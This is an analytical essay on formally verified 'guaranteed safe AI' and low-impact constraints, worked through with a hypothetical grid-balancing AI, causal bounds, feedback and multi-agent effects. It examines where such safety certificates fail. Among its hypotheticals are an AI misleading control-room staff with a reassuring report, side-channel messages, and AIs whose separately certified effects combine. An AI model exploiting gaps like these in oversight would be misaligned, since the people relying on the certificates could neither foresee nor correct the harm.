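# When Small Change in a Verified Model Means Small Change in the World: The Premises and Their Tests

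## What a proof about a model leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers apply it to processors, compilers and operating system kernels, whose designs a person can write down exactly. Several groups of researchers now want to extend the method to advanced AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gathered these proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that a test can reveal a dangerous behavior but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day.

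A proof about a model applies only to a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, and any description leaves out most of the world. One remedy is to also require that the AI change the described part of the world only a little, in the hope that the rest will then change only a little too. That inference needs further premises, which a proof about the description cannot establish.

### Three components and a certificate

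The design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's environment that predicts what would happen after a given output from the AI. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs, not whether those outputs would lead to someone being harmed.

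Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. A policy π is a rule that picks the AI's next action from its past observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Returning a set lets the modeler admit ignorance. If nobody can put a probability on how a person will behave, for example, the model can include every behavior the modeler thinks possible, and the verifier must then check them all. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result is within a permissible range. Neither the specification nor the verifier takes the real environment as an input, so the environment affects the result only through the people who wrote *m*.

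The certificates themselves have a fairly uniform shape. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set it out in the founding thesis of a program at ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research. If a condition A holds of the system's state at time t₀, then the probability that a condition B holds at a later time t₁ lies within a stated range:

A(x(t₀)) ⇒ p₁ ≤ Pr[B(x(t₁))] ≤ p₂, for every trajectory x that the model allows.

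Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check. They want level 8 or above, where a finite run at least gives a bound on how much remains unchecked. Even at level 9, a proof that failure has zero probability holds only "relative to the world model", in their words.

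One attraction of certificates is that nobody has to trust whatever finds them. A powerful AI can search for the proof, and a program small and simple enough for people to verify by hand can check it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the ARIA thesis (May 2026), that as proof search scales up, the trust base (what people still have to trust) concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

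### An AI that balances a grid

Suppose an AI balances an electricity grid. Generation has to match demand second by second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current (50 hertz in Britain) falls, and a large enough drop trips generators and blacks out customers. The example is close to real projects. Dalrymple named grid balancing among the candidates for an early demonstration. Britain's National Energy System Operator, NESO, is working with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's X, on an optimizer meant to improve the control room's instructions to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* team, part of the ARIA program, says the industry has not adopted such AI because it lacks safety guarantees.

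A verified grid controller is still some way off. Ammann warns that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and puts more hope in neural certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped its plan to fund specialized models because general-purpose ones were improving so fast, and that it would widen its toolkit beyond the control of physical systems. The agency now puts cybersecurity first, though energy dispatch remains on its list of possible applications.

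Suppose the proof exists. The AI sends new settings to generators and batteries every second. Its world model contains the grid's frequency, the flow of power along each line and the settings of the generators. It also contains the power delivered to each region and the price of that power. These last two are the boundary variables, the modeled variables through which the AI is supposed to affect everything beyond the grid. Hospitals, factories and politics belong to the wider world, meaning everything the world model leaves out.

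A certificate for this system might make the following guarantee (the numbers are invented). If the frequency is between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz at the start of an hour, and demand stays within a given band, then the probability that the frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz, or that any line exceeds its rating, is at most one in a million over that hour. The designers could add limits on delivered power and prices, which are both in the model, but not on deaths in hospitals, because the model has no variable for them.

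The gap matters even when the AI does exactly what was proved. Suppose a region draws 5 gigawatts and the AI leaves it 5 megawatts short. That is a thousandth of the region's demand, and a specification written for regions could easily permit it. But if the whole shortfall falls on one hospital that draws 5 megawatts, and its backup generator fails to start, patients are in danger even though every clause of the certificate still holds.

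### Every relevant effect, in a model that need not be complete

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, the model must also over-approximate these effects conservatively, which means allowing more possible outcomes than can really occur so that any error is on the side of caution. They add that the model need not be a complete model of the world, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the AI.

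The requirement and the remark are consistent, because a modeler may leave out any effect that does not bear on the specification. But someone has to decide which effects are relevant before there is a model to verify, and how hard that is depends on the specification.

When the specification is about frequency, the sorting is manageable, because the relevant effects are those that change the frequency, and power engineers know most of them. Some come from far outside the grid, such as Dalrymple's example of a lockdown during an epidemic, which changes the pattern of demand. Over-approximation works well here, because if the modeler lets demand range over every plausible value, the proof holds whether a lockdown, a heat wave or a football final causes the change.

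Dalrymple and colleagues, however, want the specification to encode societal risk criteria, ideally ones that people have settled by collective deliberation. For the grid, that would mean something like "the AI causes no serious harm to the public". The relevant effects would then include a dialysis ward losing power, metal solidifying in a smelter's cells, and perhaps a government falling over electricity prices. Leaving out any of these amounts to claiming that the AI can do no serious harm by that route, which the modeler can justify only after examining the route. The verifier cannot check this claim, because it receives the model as an input. Over-approximation does not help much either, because a modeler can widen the ranges only of quantities already in the model.

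Narrow deployment makes the task easier. Dalrymple aimed to model "all the causal pathways" by which task-specific deployments may cause harm, and a grid controller has fewer such pathways than a general assistant with internet access. Someone still has to establish how many the controller has.

Some critics think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply for what the model contains, because a regulator who doubts the stated capacity of a line can point to the number and contest it. The reply is weaker for omissions, because the model doesn't show a pathway it leaves out, and the regulator has to think of it independently.

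They also show how to allow for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies its specification over *n* steps of the model, then one should believe that the policy satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the grid example, an hour has 3,600 one-second steps. With ε at one in a million, the formula gives about 99.64 percent, so the allowance for model error is roughly 3,600 times the failure probability in the certificate. Most of the remaining doubt therefore concerns the model. The calculation also takes ε as given and covers only the written specification, so it does not change the hospital example.

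How good world models can become is disputed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as still hard to build.

### A limit on change, measured from a baseline

If nobody can list every harmful effect, a designer might try to limit effects in general. Dalrymple and colleagues mention specifications of this sort, which aim to be sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015) is the fullest early treatment. The usual approach is to add safety clauses to an AI's goal, such as bans on killing people, imprisoning them or reducing their happiness. This list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful and can affect more things.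 Armstrong and Levinstein propose instead that the AI pursue its goal while changing the world as little as possible.

They express this as a utility function, U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets the weight of that impact. They bound u and leave R unbounded, so that a large enough impact outweighs any task reward. In a verified system, the designer can replace the penalty with a hard limit, R ≤ δ, and use the verifier to prove that the AI stays within it. A requirement that the AI change the modeled variables only a little is a low-impact constraint.

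In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) observe that any judgment of impact needs a default world for comparison, called the baseline, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI is never successfully turned on. For the grid, the baseline here is an hour in which the AI stays off and human operators run the system as they do now. The modeled deviation is then the distance between the modeled variables under the AI's action and the same variables under the baseline.

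The designers of the grid AI might therefore require that the power delivered to each region, and its price, stay within 1 percent of their baseline values. A verifier can check this by running the model once with the AI and once without. The real grid cannot have the AI both on and off during the same hour, so nobody ever observes the baseline directly. The AI's purpose is to run the grid more cheaply, which means moving prices, so a very small δ would also leave it with nothing useful to do. Armstrong and Levinstein devote a good part of their paper to this problem, proposing ways to let a chosen benefit through.

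What the constraint offers is that the designers no longer have to think of the dialysis ward. If the power and prices that reach customers are almost the same as they would have been anyway, then it seems that hospitals, factories and governments should fare almost the same as well. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to secure something like this by measuring impact over millions or even billions of very diverse variables, and a grid model contains only electrical and commercial ones. The step from power and prices to hospitals therefore rests on bridging premises, assumptions that the verifier does not prove and that carry a bound on modeled deviation over to the wider world. There are four:

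- The fidelity premise: the real boundary variables behave as the model predicts, up to a stated error, so that a proven deviation of 1 percent in delivered power is close to 1 percent at the actual substations.
- The mediation premise: the AI affects the wider world only by changing the boundary variables, and not, for instance, through what its messages lead control-room staff to do elsewhere.
- The continuity premise: a small change in the boundary variables produces a small change in the wider world, which the hospital with the failed generator would violate.
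- The sentinel premise: any large change in the wider world would visibly move some measured variable, as a wave of factory closures would show up in demand.

Research on learned world models bears on the fidelity premise. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent work in which a system learns a world model with a measurable abstraction error, the loss from replacing the detailed environment with a simpler one. That figure could serve as the stated error, but it would not be enough on its own. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cautions that nobody can infer safety from predictive accuracy, since errors in a model's state, dynamics or feedback can propagate into unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. These measurements also compare a model only with what it represents. The mediation, continuity and sentinel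 premises are claims about hospitals, factories and the grid, so evidence for them has to come from those settings.

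## The bound on outside change and the premises it needs

Three of the bridging premises (fidelity, mediation and continuity) combine into an inequality that limits how much the wider world can change when the AI acts. The inequality doesn't use the sentinel premise, which concerns noticing changes rather than preventing them. The verifier supplies only one of the four quantities in the inequality.

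### Two versions of the same hour

A scenario, written U, contains everything the AI does not control, such as the weather, equipment faults and the condition of each hospital's generator. It also contains how people would react to any price or power cut they might face, but not their actual reactions, because those can depend on what the AI does. We hold U fixed and compare the AI's action a with the baseline a₀, in which the AI stays off.

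Once U is fixed, no randomness remains. B(a, U) denotes the values that the boundary variables take under action a, and W(a, b, U) denotes the state of the wider world when the AI takes action a and the boundary variables have the values b. W depends on a as well as b because the action might affect the wider world without going through the boundary variables. The state that actually results from action a is W(a, B(a, U), U).

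The derivation also needs a hybrid world that never occurs, W(a₀, B(a, U), U). In this world the AI stays off, yet power and prices come out exactly as if it had acted. The distance between two points is never more than the length of a detour through a third point (the triangle inequality), and here the detour goes through the hybrid. With vertical bars for distance:

|W(a, B(a, U), U) − W(a₀, B(a₀, U), U)|
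≤ |W(a, B(a, U), U) − W(a₀, B(a, U), U)| + |W(a₀, B(a, U), U) − W(a₀, B(a₀, U), U)|

In the term before the plus sign, power and prices agree and only the AI's action differs. That term is at most the leak L, the largest effect the AI can have on the wider world with the boundary variables fixed. In the term after the plus sign, the AI is off on both sides and only power and prices differ. That term is at most the gain K, the largest outside change per unit of boundary change, times the boundary change. So

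outside change ≤ L + K × boundary change.

The strict mediation premise is that L = 0, and the continuity premise is that K is finite and small enough to be useful.

The verifier knows only the model's prediction of the boundary, B̂. Suppose it has proved that B̂(a, U) and B̂(a₀, U) differ by at most ε, and suppose the real values lie within δ of the prediction for the action and for the baseline. Getting from the real boundary under the AI to the real boundary without it takes a step of δ to the prediction, a step of ε between the two predictions, and another step of δ back to reality. The boundary change is therefore at most ε + 2δ, and

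outside change ≤ L + K(ε + 2δ).

Unlike most safety proofs, a proof of ε compares two runs of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications like this, including hyperproperties, which are requirements on several runs taken together. The comparison can mislead when the model returns sets. Suppose the model allows any demand between 4 and 6 gigawatts in a region. If the verifier compares a run with the AI and 6 gigawatts of demand to a baseline run with 4, it finds a large deviation even if the AI does nothing. The verifier must use the same demand in both runs, which is what fixing U means. Widening a range is a safe way to allow for uncertainty about a single run, but a comparison also needs a rule for matching the runs.

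### Why the leak must cover abnormal conditions

In the terms of research on causation, the leak is the largest controlled direct effect when the boundary variables are held at chosen values. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the controlled direct effect of a cause on an outcome, for a particular unit or situation u, as the difference the cause makes when the intermediate variables are held this way. "Direct" can mislead here, because an influence that bypasses power and prices counts as direct even if it passes through ten unmodeled steps.

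Another example from Pearl shows why the leak must be a maximum over all boundary values. A patient takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain treatment, and the treatment works for him only with aspirin. Giving him the treatment without aspirin, which he does not take when untreated, therefore has no effect. Suppose that aspirin without the treatment has no effect either. Adding these two separately measured effects would predict that treating him achieves nothing, but he recovers when treated because he then takes aspirin too.

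A grid AI could produce the same pattern. Suppose it reports to the control room that supply is comfortable, but leaves a region slightly short of power. When supply is normal, the report changes nothing. During the shortfall, staff would notice the problem and warn the hospital in time if they didn't have the report, but with it, nobody warns the hospital. An engineer who measured the leak only at normal power levels would find none. The definition above avoids this mistake because it includes the power levels that the AI itself brings about.

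### A floor under the bound

To put numbers on the grid, let the boundary change be the largest fractional change in any region's power or price. Let the outside change be the largest fractional change in any item on a list of outside quantities, such as factory output and hospital admissions, each relative to its usual level. The following figures are invented. The verifier has proved ε = 0.02, so the AI moves power and prices by at most 2 percent in the model. The model is accurate to δ = 0.01. The gain is 3, and the leak is 0.05. Then

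0.05 + 3 × (0.02 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.17.

No item on the list moves by more than 17 percent. If the designers find that too much, they can tighten the constraint, but even at ε = 0 the bound is still 0.05 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.11. This remainder, L + 2Kδ, does not contain ε, so no constraint on modeled deviation can reduce it.

The real effect can reach the floor even when ε = 0, because ε = 0 means only that the model predicts no difference in power or prices, not that the AI does nothing. Suppose the model predicts the same delivered power with and without the AI, but the AI delivers 1 percent more than predicted and human operators would have delivered 1 percent less. The true difference is 2 percent, which a gain of 3 turns into 6 percent, and the leak can add another 5 percentage points.

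Rearranging the formula shows that keeping outside change within a tolerance T requires ε ≤ (T − L)/K − 2δ. For T = 0.20, the designers can allow ε up to 0.03. For T = 0.10, the right-hand side is negative, so they cannot meet the target by tightening the constraint alone. Reducing δ by improving the model lowers the bound twice as much as an equal cut in ε, and it does not reduce the AI's freedom to move prices.

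The bound of 2δ is pessimistic when the model makes the same mistake in both runs. A model that overstates delivered power by 1 percent with the AI and without it still predicts the difference correctly. But δ may also be too small, because optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*. So δ has to hold for the action that the AI picks out of thousands of candidates, and an average error over typical actions will understate δ.

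### Comparing distributions instead of scenarios

The bound so far compares the two worlds scenario by scenario, which can seem too strict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Here the AI changed who governs, but Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this should not count as high impact, since all sorts of minor effects could swing an election that close. They instead compare how likely each kind of future is with the AI on and with it off.

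A version of the bound also exists for this comparison, but it needs screening off instead of mediation. Screening off means that once the boundary variables are known, the AI's action gives no further information about the wider world. For the grid, across all hours in which a region receives 5 gigawatts at a given price, hospitals must have the same spread of good and bad outcomes whether the AI or human operators produced those figures. The continuity premise also changes. It now requires that the distribution of outside outcomes, given the boundary values, shift by at most K times any shift in those values.

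A claim about small changes needs a measure of distance between distributions that is small when their outcomes are close. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance, which pairs the outcomes of one distribution with those of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The paper compares a process that randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁ with a model that adds or subtracts c₂. The Wasserstein distance between them is |c₁ − c₂|, so it is small when the two numbers are close. Two other standard measures lack this property. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite unless c₁ and c₂ are exactly equal, and total variation takes its maximum value of 1 whenever the distributions do not overlap, however close they are.

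One of Armstrong and Levinstein's own candidate measures has the opposite weakness. They divide possible futures into cells and take the largest difference in any cell's probability with and without the AI. But suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to fall in any of a million cells, and with the AI in any of a million different ones. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, although the two sets of futures have nothing in common. They want so many variables that the cells outnumber the particles in the reachable universe, which would make the problem far worse. They mention "softer" versions of the measure.

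To prove the bound for Wasserstein distances, we pair the boundary values under the AI with those under the baseline so that paired values are as close together as possible on average. By screening off, each boundary value determines its outside distribution, and by continuity the outside distributions for a pair are at most K times as far apart as the two boundary values. We then pair the outside outcomes in the same way and average over all the pairs, which shows that the outside distance is at most K times the boundary distance. Asadi and colleagues prove a result of this form for models in which a random draw, with odds that do not depend on the current state, selects one of a family of deterministic responses.

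If screening off holds only approximately, a leak term returns, now defined as the largest distance between outside distributions at the same boundary values. Model error still counts twice, so the formula is again L + K(ε + 2δ), and the same inputs give 0.17. However, the guarantee is weaker because it allows the AI to harm one hospital where the baseline would have harmed another, as long as the frequency and severity of harm stay about the same. A public health agency might accept this, but the patients in the newly affected hospital probably wouldn't.

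### Neither premise implies the other

Mediation can hold while screening off fails. Suppose the AI affects hospitals only through power and prices. Under human operators, high prices mostly come on cold days, when hospitals are busy. The AI uses batteries to flatten prices on cold days and lets them rise on mild ones. Hospitals are then less busy during high-priced hours than before, so knowing whether the AI is present helps predict admissions even when the price is known. This happens because the weather affects both prices and hospitals.

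Pearl describes a class of models in which this cannot happen. They contain no causal loops, and the unmodeled influences on each variable are independent of those on every other. In such a model, observing a variable at some value and setting it to that value give the same distribution for what follows, so mediation implies screening off. Leaving a common cause such as the weather out of the model breaks the independence.

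Screening off can also hold while mediation fails. Suppose two factories compete for a scarce part, and a fair coin would decide which one gets it. Without changing power or prices, the AI sends a message that reverses the result of the coin flip. Each factory still gets the part half of the time, so the distribution is unchanged and the leak between distributions is zero. But in every scenario, the part goes to the factory that would not have received it without the message.

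### A coin that defeats the mixed argument

Mediation and unchanged distributions do not together give a bound, though they may seem the easiest premises to defend. An engineer may find mediation plausible because she can trace the routes by which the AI acts. She may also find it easier to show that the AI keeps the distribution of power and prices unchanged than to compare two runs in every scenario.

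Let U be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1. The boundary variable is B = U under the AI and B = 1 − U under the baseline. The outside is W = B xor U, which is 0 when B and U agree and 1 when they differ, so W is always 0 under the AI and always 1 under the baseline. B is a fair coin in both cases, so its distribution is the same. Mediation holds perfectly, because W depends on the action only through B. The gain is 1, since flipping B flips W. The mixed argument wrongly predicts no change in W, because a gain of 1 times a distance of 0, plus a leak of 0, is 0.

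Suppose that two districts each have a hospital, and that in each of many hours one district must bear a small power shortfall. In each hour, the coin U determines which hospital's backup generator is out of service for maintenance. Human operators learn this from a phone call and place the shortfall in the other district. The AI sees only that demand is slightly lower in the district where the hospital has cut back during maintenance, takes this as spare capacity, and places the shortfall there. Each district bears the shortfall half of the time whether the operators or the AI decide, and regional statistics look identical, but the AI always places the shortfall in the district whose hospital has no backup power, and the operators never do.

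Each correct version of the bound gives 1 here, which is exactly the change that occurs. In the scenario-by-scenario version, this is because B differs by 1 in every scenario. In the version that uses distributions, screening off fails because, among hours with B = 0, the outcome is always 0 under the AI and always 1 under the baseline. The leak between distributions is therefore 1, and so is the bound.

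The error comes from how the Wasserstein distance pairs outcomes. It minimizes the average distance between paired outcomes, so here it pairs B = 0 under the AI with B = 0 under the baseline, although the two come from different scenarios with different hospitals at risk. Comparing the joint distributions of B and U would restore the argument, since they are a distance of 1 apart. But this requires modeling the state of the hospitals' generators, which the constraint on modeled deviation was supposed to make unnecessary.

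Cheridito and Eckstein (2023), in *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models*, address the same difficulty by restricting the pairings to ones that respect a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They prove that average treatment effects, the differences in average outcome between two actions, are continuous with respect to the resulting distance. A comparison of distributions can then support causal claims, provided the graph is correct and includes common causes such as the generators.

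### Deviations that build up over time

A grid controller runs for years, and a deviation in one hour can carry into the next. Let e(t) be the distance between the real world and the baseline world after t steps. In each step the AI adds at most ε, and the existing distance carries over multiplied by at most a factor g:

e(t+1) ≤ g·e(t) + ε.

With e(0) = 0, this gives e(n) ≤ ε(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹). For ε = 0.01, the bound grows as follows.

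| Carry-over factor g | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When g is below 1, old deviations fade, as when a factory makes up a lost hour over the next day, and the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − g). When g is above 1, deviations compound, as when a missed delivery loses a customer and the lost customer leads to layoffs. The bound of 1,378 excludes nothing and is not a forecast, because factory output in a region saturates long before it could change by that factor. A difference of 0.2 in g, which would be hard to see in a single step, determines whether the bound is useful.

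Designers can avoid part of the growth by measuring deviation from a world in which the AI was never turned on, instead of measuring each step from the state the grid is already in because of the AI. The verifier then limits the total deviation in the model, but errors in the model and effects on parts of the world it omits still accumulate.

Asadi and colleagues derive the same sum for model error. If a model's one-step error is at most Δ from every state and for every action, then its error after n steps is at most Δ(1 + K̄ + … + K̄ⁿ⁻¹). K̄ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference between states, in the real system or in the model, whichever is smaller. The bound is exact for deterministic linear systems, so it cannot be tightened in general. For the grid example to keep δ = 0.01 after 100 steps, the one-step error must be at most 0.001 if K̄ is 0.9 and about 7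 × 10⁻⁸ if K̄ is 1.1.

Factors above 1 occur even in very simple settings. Asadi and colleagues compute a factor of 2 for a robot on a small grid, because an obstacle can block the robot in one square but not in a neighboring one. With a factor of 2, the error after ten steps can be up to 1,023 times the one-step error.

Work on random processes relaxes the demanding requirement that the model be accurate from every state. *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (2024) proves a basic version of the result by pairing entire histories of two processes so that they stay close for long periods. *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (2015) assumes that the influence of the unperturbed process's starting point decays geometrically, like gⁿ with g below 1. It weights one-step errors by a function of the state, so the model may be badly wrong in extreme conditions if the process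 seldom reaches them. This helps when studying average behavior, but less in a safety case for a grid, which is largely about extreme conditions.

A model is sometimes wrong by more than any stated δ. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this with a factor, written here as (1 − p)ⁿ, that shrinks with time whatever the value of g. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, confidence that the model held throughout is 37 percent. Reaching 99 percent over the same period requires a p of about 1 in 100,000. The formula also requires that p bound the chance of failure at each step given that no earlier step failed. Without that condition, one can only add up the chances, and 1,000 steps at 0.001 add up to 1, which leaves no guarantee. A g below 1 helps after an isolated failure because the extra deviation fades, but it does not undo harm to a patient in the meantime.

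### Feedback between the grid and the outside

Influence also runs back into the grid. When prices rise, factories cut demand, and this changes power flows and prices again. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems near a desired state, has a name for the well-behaved case. A system is incrementally input-to-state stable if the distance between any two of its histories obeys

|x(k) − x̂(k)| ≤ β(|x(0) − x̂(0)|, k) + γ(‖u − û‖).

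Here x and x̂ are the two histories, and u and û are the inputs that drive them. The function β falls to zero as the step number k grows, and γ is small when the inputs are close. The definition suits this problem because one history can be the wider world with the AI and the other the wider world without it, each driven by its own power and prices. The recursion with g below 1 is a special case, with β equal to gᵏ times the initial distance and γ equal to the input difference divided by 1 − g.

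Finding a Lyapunov function is enough to establish this property. Such a function is a mathematical stand-in for energy, and here it measures the separation between two histories. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a neural network as this function and formally verifies it for systems whose equations are unknown. But the paper assumes a defined state space that the system never leaves, and nobody has such a description of a region's hospitals, factories and politics.

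When the parts influence each other, the stability of each part is not enough to bound outside change. Suppose that, apart from feedback, the AI and the model's errors move the boundary by at most 0.04, as in the grid example, and that an outside change of w moves it by another h·w. Then w ≤ 0.05 + 3 × (0.04 + h·w), which rearranges to w ≤ 0.17/(1 − 3h). The bound is the earlier 0.17 with no feedback (h = 0), 0.425 with h = 0.2, and 1.7 with h = 0.3. At h = 1/3 the denominator reaches zero, and the argument gives no bound.

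This is the simplest case of the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that a loop is stable when the gains around it multiply to less than 1. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems* extends such results to incremental stability, which compares two histories. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) covers large networks of nonlinear parts and explains that one must use information about how strongly each part influences the others. For the grid, treating demand as part of U, unaffected by the AI's prices, implicitly sets h to zero.

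### Many AIs, each with low impact

If a hundred operators each install an AI whose outside effect is provably at most 0.01, switching the AIs on one at a time and applying the triangle inequality at each switch bounds the total effect at 1.0. How close the total comes to 1.0 depends on how the effects combine. A hundred independent deviations of 0.01, each as likely up as down, typically add up to about 0.1. But copies of one AI reading the same market prices tend to deviate in the same direction, and then the total is the sum of the individual effects.

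Even the sum is valid only if each AI's bound holds whatever the other AIs are doing. Armstrong and Levinstein give a case in which it doesn't. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it. One AI, Alice, outputs the laser's x-coordinate, and another, Bob, outputs the y-coordinate. Each has low impact on the assumption that the other is off, because a laser with only one correct coordinate misses. With both on, the laser hits, so two AIs that each have zero effect alone have a very large effect together.

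Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately combine low-impact AIs to produce a large, useful effect. They also recognize the risk that a series of low-impact AIs could accidentally have a large joint impact that none has alone. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but call this a patch rather than a principled solution. Their asteroid scheme also relies on indifference, since neither AI cares how the world turns out if the other is on. A designer would therefore have to show that the indifference added as a safeguard prevents joint effects rather than enabling them.

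The small-gain condition applies again when AIs react to each other. Suppose each AI's region deviates by 0.01 on its own, plus 0.1 times the deviation of every other AI's region. With five AIs, each region's deviation is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.017. With ten it is at most 0.1, and with eleven there is no bound. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, prove a condition for networks of any size, using a matrix that lists how strongly each part affects each other part. In the linear case, the matrix's spectral radius, its growth factor under repeated multiplication, must be below 1. In the example, the spectral radius is 0.1 times the number of other AIs, so it reaches 1 when an eleventh AI is added. The first ten certificates don't change when that happens, so someone has to redo the calculation for the whole network each time another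 operator installs an AI.

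## The premise that all influence passes through modeled variables

The mediation premise is a claim about the paths through which the AI affects hospitals and factories. Causal graphs are the standard notation for such claims.

### The grid as a graph

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable that it affects directly. A small graph for one hour of the grid example has seven nodes and eight arrows:

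- from the AI's generator settings to delivered power and to price
- from the weather to price and to hospital outcomes
- from delivered power to hospital outcomes and to factory output
- from price to factory output
- from the condition of the hospital's backup generator to hospital outcomes

Known variables "d-separate" two other variables in a graph if they block every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. The two variables are then independent, given the known ones, in every probability distribution that fits the graph. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) reviews the three patterns that decide whether a path is open. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path in a chain, such as settings → power → hospital, and in a fork, such as price ← weather → hospital. In a collider, such as settings → price ← weather, the path is blocked until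 someone learns the middle variable. A price can be high because the AI raised it or because the day is cold, so anyone who sees a high price and knows that the AI did not cause it can infer cold weather.

Knowing delivered power blocks the chain from the settings to the hospital. But price is a collider, so knowing it opens the path settings → price ← weather → hospital. This is how the AI's presence could help predict admissions in the earlier example of flattened prices on cold days. Also knowing the weather closes the path again.

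Power, price and weather also make up the Markov blanket of the settings. This is Pearl's term for the smallest set of variables that makes a node independent of everything else in the graph. It consists of the node's parents (the variables that affect it), its children, and the other parents of its children. In this graph the settings have no parents, their children are power and price, and weather is the other parent of price.

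Now suppose that the AI meets a city's demand by running a diesel plant on the outskirts instead of the distant gas plant that human operators would have used. Delivered power and price are the same, but the exhaust sends people with asthma to hospital. The graph needs another chain, settings → air quality → hospital. None of the known variables lies on this chain, so power, price and weather no longer separate the AI from the hospital.

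Designers who know about the exhaust can add air quality to the boundary variables and have the verifier limit it. They could instead add the generator settings, which would cover every effect the generators have on their surroundings. But the low-impact constraint would then hold the AI to roughly the settings the operators would have chosen, leaving the AI nothing to do.

The seven nodes form 21 pairs, and the graph connects eight of them. Leaving the other 13 unconnected means assuming that neither variable in each pair directly affects the other. The diesel exhaust makes this assumption false for settings and hospital outcomes. An unnecessary arrow only weakens the guarantee, but omitting a necessary one can make it false.

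### A boundary that leaks a little

Few real boundaries are perfect, so it would help to have a way to measure how far one falls short, and Critch proposes one in the LessWrong post *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He treats the world as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, and divides its state into four parts. The viscera V are the inside of a system. The active boundary A is the part of its boundary that the viscera mainly control, and the passive boundary P is the part that the environment mainly controls. The environment E is everything else. Critch calls this arrangement an approximate directed Markov blanket because influence runs outward through A and inward through P. In the grid, V can be the AI and the generators it runs, A the delivered power and prices, P the demand readings the AI receives, and E the wider world.

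Two quantities measure what crosses without using the proper channel:

infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Primes mark the next time step. I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average amount that learning Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats. Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum.

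Exfiltration is the one that matters for the grid. Suppose a forecaster knows the present state of every hospital and factory, along with power, prices and demand readings, and wants to predict the outside world an hour from now. If learning which generators are running would improve the forecast, exfiltration is above zero, and the diesel exhaust makes this the case. Critch calls a forecast that ignores the viscera a situation rule, and such a rule can be exactly right only if exfiltration is zero.

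A safety case would need Agg to be the maximum, because an average can make a large leak in a single hour look negligible. If the AI leaks one bit of information in one hour out of a thousand, the average is 0.0007 nats, while the maximum is 0.69 nats.

Zero exfiltration also does not prove that the AI has no side route. Suppose the AI is deterministic and the outside world keeps an archive of every reading it has received. The forecaster can then work out the generator settings from the archive, so learning them adds nothing, and exfiltration is zero even while generator exhaust drifts over the city. Mutual information tests only for screening off, which can hold without mediation. In practice, nobody could compute exfiltration, because Critch insists that his four parts describe the whole world without simplification.

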